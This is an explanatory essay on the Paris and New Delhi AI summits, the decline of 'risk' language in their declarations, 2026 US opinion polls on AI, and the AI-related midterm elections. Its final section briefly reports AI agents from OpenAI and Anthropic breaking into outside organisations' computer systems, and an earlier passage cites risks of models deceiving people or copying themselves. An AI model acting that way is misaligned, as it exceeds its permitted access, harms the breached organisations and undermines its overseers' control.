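France hosted the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, when the safety frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul were due. It called the meeting the AI Action Summit, leaving "safety" out of the name, and gave most of the programme to subjects other than safety. India co-chaired the meeting and hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi a year later. More governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration than any earlier summit text, and it is the only one that does not contain the word "risk".

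### Five themes in Paris

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* lists five themes for the discussions. Akin Gump's *France Hosts Third International AI Summit*, a law firm's briefing, gives the aims in more detail:

1. Public interest AI: build open infrastructure with social, economic and environmental benefits.
2. Future of work: discuss how AI could improve productivity and well-being.
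3. Innovation and culture: help AI developers work with other industries, especially the creative ones.
4. Trust in AI: strengthen the means of building trust, based on a scientific consensus about safety and security.
5. Global governance: make the international governance of AI effective and inclusive.

Safety had taken up most of the time at Bletchley Park, but in Paris it was part of one of five themes, while work had a theme of its own. The People's Panel of 2023 had asked for help for workers and had seen little about it on the Bletchley Park agenda, so the French programme was closer to some of the public's worries, even though less time went to frontier AI.

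France also wanted investment. *France's AI Action Summit*, a summary by the think tank CSIS, says that inviting more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries made consensus much harder to reach but helped France attract interest in its AI sector. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the transatlantic policy think tank CEPA, describes the summit as a contest over who could pay for computing power and bring AI into industry. The French government announced commitments of more than €109 billion over the following years, and the European Commission presented its own plan, InvestAI. Investors may have already planned some of the spending France announced and saved the news for the summit, so the €109 billion does not measure what the meeting achieved.

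In the summit's closing statement (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025), the signatories set six priorities, from wider access to AI to closer international cooperation. They announced a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also noted that this was the first summit to discuss AI's energy use. The only risks they named were those "to information integrity", meaning roughly that AI could make it harder to know what is true.

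The statement did little to follow up on Seoul. Ministers there had hoped to have proposals on risk thresholds ready before Paris, but the statement contains none. Its signatories "note" companies' voluntary commitments but do not mention that the deadline for safety frameworks had arrived, or that several companies had missed it. They also do not mention the International AI Safety Report, although its first full edition had come out less than two weeks before the summit and ministers in Seoul had said they looked forward to it.

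### Why the United States and Britain did not sign

The Canadian copy of the statement lists 58 states, including China and India, together with the EU and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* counts 61 countries. Neither count includes the United States or Britain, although they are home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

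US Vice President J. D. Vance had made his government's attitude clear in a speech to the summit. "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity," he said, and not about AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He made four points:

1. American AI would remain the best in the world, and the US wanted to be other countries' preferred partner.
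2. Excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off.
3. AI had to stay free of ideological bias.
4. The US would pursue growth in AI that benefits workers, whom it would make more productive and never replace.

The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU* highlights his remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". But much of his criticism had little to do with the safety of frontier models. He complained about the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online content, and about its data protection law, which he said burdened small firms with endless costs. He also argued that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies, as some critics of frontier regulation had argued at the time of the Bletchley Park summit.

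The German broadcaster DW reported that Vance left after speaking. In his closing address, President Macron said that he too wanted to cut red tape, but that trustworthy AI needed regulation. Both governments therefore wanted faster growth but disagreed about whether rules would help or hinder it.

The US did not explain its refusal to sign, as the Law Gazette points out. LBC's *UK appears not to have signed leaders’ declaration at AI summit* (2025) mentions reports that American officials disliked the wording, which included "sustainable and inclusive AI". Such an objection would fit Vance's speech, but the reports are unconfirmed.

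The British government did give reasons, and they suggest the opposite. It told the BBC that it agreed with much of the text but found too little "practical clarity" on global governance and too little on the harder questions of national security. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) adds that, according to Downing Street, the statement did not reflect the government's position on opportunity or security. In July, Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to another peer.

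The complaint was accurate, since the statement does not mention national security. But in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, said it was difficult to pinpoint what in the text the government disagreed with. A government can sign a statement it considers incomplete, and Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, argued in its press release *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the refusal damaged Britain's standing. Britain's conduct a year later gives more reason to doubt the government's explanation.

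### New Delhi

The AI Impact Summit opened on 16 February 2026 and lasted most of a week. India presented itself as a leader of the "middle powers", countries that want a say in AI without depending entirely on the United States or China.

*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a decisive shift from "theoretical hazards" to spreading the benefits of AI. It reports that hundreds of thousands of people attended the summit, including representatives of more than 100 countries.

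The largest figures were again for investment. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, claimed more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments, according to NewsX's *What is Delhi AI Declaration*. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment but weaker on binding commitments, and reported that people who had hoped for a real change in global governance left with mixed feelings.

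India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the declaration, whose seven parts cover subjects such as access to AI resources, science, skills and energy efficiency. The signatories mostly "take note of" or "recognize" new platforms and guidelines, including a charter on spreading access to AI and a collection of successful uses of AI for other countries to copy. In diplomatic language, taking note of a document means acknowledging it without endorsing it. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times in about 916 words.

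The part on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the subject of the Bletchley Park summit. In it, governments agree that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", but do not say what those aspects are. They also recognise the value of voluntary, industry-led measures and welcome the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, tests and good practice that could help countries without their own testing institute.

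The final bargaining did not remove any language on risk. On 10 February, EU officials circulated a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It is almost identical to the final text and contains neither the word "risk" nor the word "safety". Negotiators may have cut such language from an earlier draft, or the Indian organisers may never have included it.

The reported number of signatories ranges from 88 to 91, partly because some reports count international organisations. The number also varies because countries kept joining, according to NeGD's *More countries join the New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, an Indian government notice. The ministry's list has 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel.

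Britain signed too, although its objections in Paris apply at least as strongly to the New Delhi text, which is no clearer on global governance and barely covers security. The government may have changed its mind about signing weak texts, or its stated reasons for not signing in Paris may not have been the decisive ones. The American signature is easier to explain, because the New Delhi declaration contains neither "sustainable" nor "inclusive", the words to which US officials had reportedly objected. In Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’*, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, takes the US endorsement as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved".

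Companies made two promises of their own, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes these as voluntary too. Companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments plan for changes in employment, and to test models in more languages and cultural settings. Both promises could be useful, and the testing might also improve safety, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may not refuse it in Hindi. But unlike the Seoul commitments, neither promise could require a company to hold back a model.

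The next summit is due in Geneva in 2027, and CEPA names the United Arab Emirates as the partner for 2028.

### Counting "risk" and "safety"

CEPA claims that the New Delhi declaration does not use "risk" or "safety", whereas the Bletchley Park text repeats both. Readers can check this against the table, which shows how often each word appears in the body of the texts, including "risks" and "risk-based" but not titles or lists of signatories. It also gives the rate per 1,000 words, because the texts differ in length. For example, "risk" appears 18 times in the 1,135 words of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), a rate of 15.9 per 1,000 words (18/1,135 × 1,000).

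| Text | Words (approx.) | "Risk": uses (per 1,000 words) | "Safety": uses (per 1,000 words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park declaration, 2023 | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 12 (10.6) |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 682 | 4 (5.9) | 8 (11.7) |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 1,700 | 22 (13) | 20 (12) |
| Paris statement, 2025 | 796 | 1 (1.3) | 4 (5.0) |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | 916 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

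CEPA is right about New Delhi, but its account of a gradual shift is less certain because the result for 2024 depends on which text is counted. The word "risk" is much rarer in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), which the leaders signed, than it was at Bletchley Park. In the ministers' statement of the following day, which the Australian government reproduces, it is nearly as common as at Bletchley Park. If the statement is included, the large drop comes between Seoul and Paris.

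A count also treats very different uses of a word alike. One of the 20 uses of "safety" in the ministers' statement is in the phrase "social safety nets", and one of the four in Paris is in the name of the Bletchley Park summit. "Risk-based" describes a style of regulation, not a particular danger. A text can also address danger without using the counted words, as the New Delhi signatories did when they called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI. "Risk" appears so rarely in the Paris text that a single extra sentence could have doubled its rate.

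At Bletchley Park, governments named cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation and loss of control as areas of risk. In Seoul, ministers were more specific, recognising that severe risks could come from models that help people make chemical or biological weapons, or that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The Paris signatories named only risks to information integrity, and those in New Delhi named no danger at all. Dawn described the New Delhi declaration as cautious about risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of those risks.

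The change extended beyond catastrophic risk. Data privacy, which ranked highest among Americans' worries about AI in 2018, appears in the Bletchley Park declaration and in both Seoul texts but not in those from Paris or New Delhi. Employment received more attention over time, although in New Delhi mainly as a need for new skills rather than a fear of losing work.

The comparison shows which statements about danger governments were willing to sign together, and by 2026 there were hardly any. It does not measure what governments did outside the summits. A ministry can fund model testing while its leader signs a declaration about access to computing power, and the British institute kept testing models throughout.

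### Did the hosts reflect their own publics?

Public worry had not faded in the same way. Four days before the Paris summit opened, *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reported on a poll in which Britons favoured banning AI that is "smarter than human". The poll measured policy preference, not worry, but the result is in line with the British government's 2023 survey, in which most people wanted independent experts to test powerful AI.

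In the hosts' defence, British or American opinion may not be a good guide to opinion elsewhere. Pew Research Center asked its usual question in 25 countries in the first half of 2025, and 34% of people in the median country were more concerned than excited. The share was about half in the United States, roughly a third in France and roughly a fifth in India. On this evidence, an Indian government that talked mostly about opportunity was not obviously out of step with its voters.

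The 2021 World Risk Poll is less favourable to that argument, since more people in South Asia expected AI to mostly harm their country than to mostly help it. The result covers the whole region and predates ChatGPT, but it makes it hard to describe Indians as simply optimistic. People who have heard little about AI may not be concerned about it yet but may still expect harm when an interviewer asks.

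The contrast between South Korea and the United States is a bigger problem for the argument that governments followed public concern, because the less concerned country put more emphasis on risk. South Korea had the lowest concern of all the countries in Pew's survey, at 16%, and in 2021 it had the widest gap between people expecting help and people expecting harm. Yet it co-hosted the summit that produced the most detailed language on severe risks and the promise not to release dangerous models. In the United States, about half the public was more concerned than excited, almost the same share as in 2023, and half still described themselves as worried in August 2026. Yet the US vice president went to Paris to talk about opportunity.

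Public opinion seems to have had little effect on the summits' agendas. The hosts' interests explain the themes better. France wanted investment for its AI companies, and India wanted influence and cheaper access to computing power. Low concern at home may have made it easier for India to leave risk out, but it did not determine that choice.

### The French consultation and the place of civil society

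Before the summit, the French organisers opened a public consultation with Make.org, a platform where people post proposals and vote on those of others, and with researchers at the university Sciences Po. The consultation attracted several thousand contributions.

Several thousand people took part, more than most polls interview, but that doesn't make them representative. They chose to participate, as in an opt-in panel, and weighting could not correct for an unusual interest in AI or politics. Such an exercise is better for collecting ideas than for measuring how many people hold them. The People's Panel in London had only 11 members, but they were chosen by lottery and spent several days in learning and discussion.

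The Paris statement does not mention the consultation. Some of its six priorities may match what participants proposed, since both covered broad subjects such as work and access. But a match would be weak evidence of influence, because governments and campaigners were already discussing those subjects. To show influence, the organisers could have published each leading proposal with a note on whether negotiators had accepted it and why.

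Organised groups had somewhat more access to the Paris preparations. *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* reports that the governance working group, which Singh and Verdier chaired for India and France, met for seven months and included 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil-society organisations. Civil-society organisations outnumbered companies but held fewer than a fifth of the places. The group looked for points of agreement and mapped what AI governance needed. Its members had a chance to influence the discussion but no vote on the leaders' statement.

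Anyone could attend the New Delhi summit, but many people who had questions for the organisers were sidelined. Alanoca and Okolo relay criticism from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, that the dates clashed with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. Nelson spoke on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had put in a distant room for the last session of the last day. Karen Hao, a journalist on the same panel, warned that companies were gaining control over what words such as "sovereignty" and "regulation" mean in these debates.

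Alanoca and Okolo argue that misleading claims go unchallenged when critics are absent. They give the example of Sam Altman of OpenAI, who played down AI's energy use by saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy. Campaigners might not have changed the declaration, but they could have asked him for figures. Geneva may present different obstacles to attendance, because it is one of the world's most expensive cities and many participants will need visas. Alanoca and Okolo ask the organisers to involve civil society in designing the agenda and to help people who cannot afford to come.

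### Abandonment or a wider agenda

Many observers regard the two summits as a retreat. Bologa writes that the world in which governments tried to regain control of AI "has vanished", and that the summits now revolve around growth and competition. Alanoca and Okolo see a clear move away from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions. They think none of the summits, including Bletchley Park, made solidarity and the effects on society central. Kak dismissed the New Delhi declaration as "another round of generic voluntary promises".

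Others welcomed the change. An article published by eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes digital trade in developing countries, calls Paris a success that brought clarity to the debate and ended Bletchley Park's focus on risk. There is a good case for this view. Most of the 90 states that endorsed the New Delhi declaration have no company developing frontier models and cannot test or regulate one at home. A health minister in such a country may reasonably care more about whether doctors can afford an AI system, and whether it works in the local language, than about a laboratory in California. People who never get access to a useful technology also lose out, but polls about worry are unlikely to measure that loss.

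The summits could have widened their agenda without dropping risk. The Bletchley Park declaration already covered the digital divide and helping developing countries build capacity. In Seoul, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement with separate sections on safety, innovation and inclusivity. France and India both signed it, as did Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, so a government could evidently ask for access to AI and still describe how a model might help someone make a weapon.

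Political agreement had become harder by 2025, however. The United States signed in Seoul under President Biden, but the Trump administration would not sign even the mild statement in Paris. To keep more about risk in its declaration, India would probably have had to accept fewer signatures, and perhaps lose the American one. It chose a text that nearly everyone could sign. That kept the United States and China in the same process, but in New Delhi they agreed mostly on the benefits of AI.

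## What the polls of 2026 show and why they differ

The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose 14 points between 2022 and 2023, then hardly changed through four summits and several generations of AI models. Pew Research Center measured it at 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

Other pollsters published more striking figures in the autumn of 2026, but the figures differed. Depending on the poll cited, a campaigner could have claimed that a third or nearly three-quarters of Americans feared AI might escape control or destroy humanity.

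### A flat average with opposite trends inside it

Pew's two-point rise in the last year is too small to count as evidence of a change. It surveyed 5,023 people in 2025 and, as McClain and Park report, 3,488 people on 22–28 June 2026. The margin of error for the difference between two samples combines the uncertainty in both:

margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

For these two surveys, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(0.25/5,023 + 0.2496/3,488) = 0.0216, or ±2.2 percentage points. The rise is smaller than this margin, even before allowing for weighting. If weighting increased the variance by a factor of 1.67, as in the Annenberg survey that summer, the margin would be ±2.8 points.

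Opinion did change in two of the four age groups. Among adults under 30, the "more concerned" share rose from 39% in 2024 to 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, the first majority in that group. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. The other two groups moved by three points or less over the same three years, so the average stayed flat.

If each survey included 400 people under 30 and weighting doubled the variance, a change in that group would need to exceed about ten points to rule out chance. The 16-point rise since 2024 would exceed that threshold, but the eight-point rise in the last year would not. A separate survey by Gallup and Bentley University supports the trend (Gallup, 2026). It found that Americans' attitudes towards AI became less favourable in 2026 after improving for two years, with the largest decline among young adults.

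Worry about jobs may be part of the reason. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% to 73%. Among those aged 50 to 64, it rose only from 69% to 72%.

In July, about two weeks after Pew finished interviewing, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pew's 52% therefore does not reflect reactions to the breach or to the September warnings from AI researchers and executives, which only the autumn polls can measure.

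### Why estimates of fear range from 33% to 73%

Four polls from September and October asked Americans about extinction or loss of control. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports the lowest figure, from a poll that ABC and the Washington Post ran on Ipsos' KnowledgePanel, a probability panel. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes Public First's poll for Politico, which surveyed 2,064 adults online. Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac University conducted the other two.

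| Poll | What people judged | Answers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | "High risk" | 33% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, voters | Whether AI could get out of control and threaten humankind | Agreement that it could | 62% |
| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September | Risk that AI will destroy humanity | Moderate, significant or almost certain | 63% |
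| Quinnipiac | Their own concern | Concerned | 73% |

Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will destroy humanity could consistently belong to the majority in three of these polls. She might be concerned, agree that AI could get out of control, and call the risk moderate. She would probably not call it high, so the ABC figure would exclude her.

Much of the spread comes from how serious a risk respondents must see before the pollster counts them. In the Politico poll, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Without the moderate group, the total drops from 63% to 37%, four points above ABC's result. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) said that about two-thirds of respondents to the same poll warned of "moderate risk", although most of those people had chosen a stronger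 answer.

The word "could" makes it easier to say yes to the Reuters/Ipsos question, as "could eventually" did in the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll, where the result was 76%. Comparing the 33% or the 63% with that older figure doesn't show that fear has fallen since then, and comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with Pew's 52% doesn't show that it has risen.

Insincere responses may also have inflated the share of extreme answers in the online poll. If 17% of Americans were really almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, far more of them would probably name AI as a leading political issue than the issue rankings show.

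ABC asked respondents to rate several dangers on the same scale, so its figure for extinction can be compared with the others. Extinction came last, after hacking of secure computer systems (73% "high risk"), the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and greater economic inequality (54%). As in Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the order is more informative than any single percentage, and it fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms. Still, it is remarkable that a third of the public sees a high risk of extinction, which many experts consider unlikely.

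The choice of cut-off also affects how partisan the fear appears. In the Politico poll, the same share of Trump and Harris voters (17%) chose "almost certain", but 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters saw a significant risk. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

### Bad for society, or just not good?

The polls on AI's effect on society disagree for a different reason: they offer different answer choices. In a poll taken over the four days to 20 September, 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact, according to *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. A month later, ABC reported that 57% considered it bad for society. The table includes Pew's question, although it is about feelings, because its middle option shows how much the choices affect the answers.

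| Poll | Question | Negative | Positive | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, September | Is AI having a negative or positive impact on society? | 39% | 11% | 50% not sure or no answer |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, October | Is AI bad or good for society? | 57% | 42% | 1% |
| Pew, June | More concerned or more excited about AI in daily life? | 52% | 9% | 37% equally concerned and excited |

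Half of the Reuters/Ipsos sample took no side, while nearly everyone in the ABC poll did, so the 18-point gap does not mean that opinion collapsed between September and October. If the two samples held the same views, the unsure people would have split 31 to 18 in favour of "good" when they had to choose. The ABC poll had more critics of AI than the Reuters/Ipsos poll, but the increase in supporters was even larger.

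Without the unsure respondents, 78% were negative in the Reuters/Ipsos poll and 58% in the ABC poll, which reverses the order of the two headline figures. The questions also differ. Reuters/Ipsos asked about the impact AI is having now, which some people may think it is too early to judge.

Positive answers range from 9% to 42%, varying much more than negative ones. Many Americans seem willing to accept AI without being keen on it. Only 2% told ABC that it was extremely good for society, while 17% called it extremely bad. They split almost evenly on its effect on themselves, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad. People can benefit from AI and still dislike what they expect it to do to everyone else.

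### Too fast, slower, paused or stopped

Support for restraint falls as the proposed action becomes more drastic. A poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, asked only about the pace of AI development. It found that 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). The poll of 2,140 adults, conducted on 24–28 September, had a margin of error of ±2.9 points (AP-NORC, 2026), so the majority is well beyond sampling error.

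In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 people, 55% said slowing down AI would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and the rest were unsure or gave no answer. In the Politico poll, 48% of Americans preferred to pause development to reduce the risks, 31% preferred to continue, and 22% did not know. The CBS News and YouGov poll included the option of stopping completely, which very few chose.

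These results are compatible because someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want better tests before each release but oppose a pause. People also differ about what a slowdown or pause involves. A pause could last six months, as in the 2023 letter, or continue until scientists solve a particular problem, and it could apply to only the largest models or to all AI. A politician who backs a pause therefore cannot assume that all 64% would support it.

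The wording of the Politico poll probably made a pause more attractive. Digi24, a Romanian news site, describes the choice as one between pausing because AI is already good enough and continuing in order to gain "significant benefits". Neither option fully matched the view that AI was not yet good enough but was too dangerous to develop further. If the question had mentioned a drawback of pausing, such as slower medical research, fewer respondents might have favoured it.

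### Safety and the race with China

The Reuters/Ipsos poll also asked what mattered more for the United States, and 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly, while 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. Americans still appear to care about the race, since CBS News reported in the same week that most of them thought the country had to develop AI faster than China.

Both results can be true because the polls asked different questions. Someone can consider safety more important than leadership and still want both. The Reuters/Ipsos question did not say that safety would mean losing the country's lead, and CBS did not ask people to give up safety to beat China. AP-NORC asked people to rate each goal separately. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many or more said the same about protecting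 workers. About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

Politico came closest to testing a real trade-off by asking people whether they would accept their country falling behind if that made AI development safer. In Canada and Britain, 53% said they would. Nearly half of Trump voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. A government that wanted to act on the 73% would therefore need to find out how many people would still support safety if it meant giving something up.

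### Six countries and the question of trust

Public First put the same questions to adults in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany. Support for pausing AI development ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, while between 30% and 40% in each country wanted development to continue. Only the British figure is above half, although Digi24 describes the results as majority support for a pause. More than half of adults in every country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and nearly two-thirds did in the United States, Canada, Britain and France.

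The similarity between countries in Politico's poll is informative because Politico asked the same questions in each. Pew's 2025 survey found much larger differences, but it covered 25 countries. Politico polled six wealthy Western ones, so its results don't show what people in India or South Korea think.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, an American think tank, interprets the results as a familiar technology panic. He points out that at least a third of respondents in every country except Spain had rarely or never used AI, so most people had heard frightening stories without feeling the benefits. If he is right, fear should decline as people use AI more. The trend among young Americans counts against this, because most of them already use chatbots and their concern has grown. Using AI may not ease people's worries about their careers, even if it reassures them about the product.

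People in all six countries tended to believe that AI researchers who warned of disaster were sincere, rather than marketing their products. Trump voters were more likely than Harris voters to think the warnings were marketing. Many people still distrusted the companies. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

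Americans had little faith in their political leaders on AI either. AP-NORC found that 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue. Concern was common in both parties, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying AI was developing too fast.

### What rose in 2026

Reuters/Ipsos found fear of losing control of AI at about the same level as in August 2025, even though AI agents had attacked a real company during the year. On the poll's question about society, the share giving a negative answer reached a new high of 39% in September, up from 36% in August. If the August sample had a similar margin of error, however, that three-point difference could easily be chance.

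Expectations about jobs changed more. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share expecting an increase fell from 13% to 7%. Pew found a slower rise in the share expecting fewer jobs, from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, but Pew asks about the next 20 years. In May, CBS News found 65% expecting a decrease and 18% expecting an increase. The 18% is over three times Pew's 5%, perhaps because the CBS question set no time limit and had no "not sure" option.

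PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) describes an AP-NORC survey with the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago in which Americans had also become more concerned about AI's environmental effects over the past year. The evidence of rising concern is strongest for jobs, electricity and water, which are closer to people's lives than a model escaping human control.

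Demand for regulation may also have risen, but the evidence depends on which polls one compares. In Public First's 2023 poll, 33% wanted to slow down, while 64% answered "too fast" in AP-NORC's later poll, which suggests a large increase. But the AI Policy Institute's 2023 poll found 72% in favour of slowing down, and 55% told Reuters/Ipsos in 2026 that a slowdown would be good, which suggests a decrease. The questions and samples differ within each pair, so neither comparison can establish a trend. Rutgers' August 2026 poll found majority support for strict regulation, but a single poll can't show whether that support has grown.

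### AI in the midterm elections

Before the summer, far more voters feared AI than considered it a top issue. *NEW POLL* (Jain, 2026) reports on interviews with 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all respondents thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

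By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that highly. That is about 7% of those who expected extinction, barely more than the 6% among all voters. This is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that humanity is likely to die out. Some respondents may have given the extinction answer without much thought, while others may have felt that politicians could do nothing, or that the danger was too distant to affect their vote.

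The events of the summer did not make AI a leading national issue by November. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that an AP-NORC survey put the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. When the CBS News (2026) exit poll asked voters to choose one top issue, they chose the economy most often, followed by the state of democracy. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports that AI came last on the list used by the Republican polling firm Cygnal, with 1% choosing it as what drove their vote. This 1% can't be read as a fall from Jain's 6%, because Jain's respondents could name two issues, while Cygnal asked what had decided the vote.

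The result for data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, was very different. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Voters can name several major factors but only one top issue, so both exit-poll results can be right.

Mills reports that opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. A town is more likely to vote on data centres if a developer wants to build one there, so these places are not a random sample. Like a poll question about a single issue, a ballot measure also lets voters reject a data centre without ranking it against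 other concerns such as the cost of housing.

Some votes against data centres reflected local concerns rather than AI risk. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August poll of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why in their own words, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life, 13% a broad distrust of AI or its industry, and 10% the cost of electricity or water. The most common reasons were local, but general attitudes to AI also mattered. CBS found that people who thought AI would do more harm than good were more opposed to a local data centre.

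The researchers argue that the issue of data centres helped Democrats, who won control of Congress. Among opponents of data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic traits. But a survey taken at one point in time cannot show whether people chose Democrats because of data centres or adopted their candidates' position. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll also opposed a data centre in their area, and most of them still voted Republican.

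Politicians nevertheless had reason to pay attention. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, from opposite parties, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, an adviser to Democratic campaigns, took their shift as a sign of public resistance but told Newsweek that he had not seen the governors' private polling.

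Respondents to Cygnal's post-election poll also put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies among the industries Democrats should crack down on. These voters supported action even though they had not made AI their priority. A new Congress could ease much of the anger over data centres with rules on water, noise and electricity prices, but those rules would not affect the testing or release of frontier models.

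## High-level meetings on AI risk since June 2026

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's computer systems in July 2026, and at the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations' systems during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* links political leaders' growing concern to rogue agents like these. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX called for slower development and stricter safety measures, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later argued that when the developers of a technology call its risks profound, the world has a responsibility to take them seriously, as ABC Color's *Guterres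 advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026) reports. Sunak had given much the same reason for holding the first summit in 2023.

### Évian, Geneva and New York

France's initiative began before any of these disclosures, though the breaches may have made it more urgent. As host of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, France brought political leaders together with the heads of AI companies in Évian on 17 June. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) describes President Macron's meeting of 9 November as a continuation of those contacts. G7 statements are not legally binding, so the contact between political leaders and AI companies was the main thing that carried over from Évian.

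The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, where Guterres presented the warnings of the UN's scientific panel. The dialogue placed no obligations on the countries that attended. Guterres said in November that 111 of them had never before taken part in discussions on AI (UA.News, *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*). That would mean at most 82 of the UN's 193 members had taken part earlier, yet 90 states had endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration in February, so he was probably counting a narrower kind of participation. Even so, the dialogue was open to many governments that had not been at the Bletchley Park or Seoul summits.

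On 23 September, during France's presidency of the Security Council, the Council's 15 members heard from the heads of leading AI laboratories, including Altman and Amodei. Clubic's *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* reports that the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, warned of capabilities in frontier models that nobody had anticipated. The session was only a discussion. Of the bodies that took up AI risk in these months, only the Security Council can bind every UN member, though the United States and China can each veto its resolutions.

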